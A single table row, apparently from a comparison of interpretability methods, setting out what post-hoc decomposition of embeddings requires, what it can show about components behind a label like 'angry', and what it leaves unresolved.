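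| Post-hoc decomposition | Many embeddings, and measurements or listeners to name the components | Which components added to "angry", if the output layer is linear | Whether a component named "loud" holds only loudness, and what the unreconstructed part contributed |
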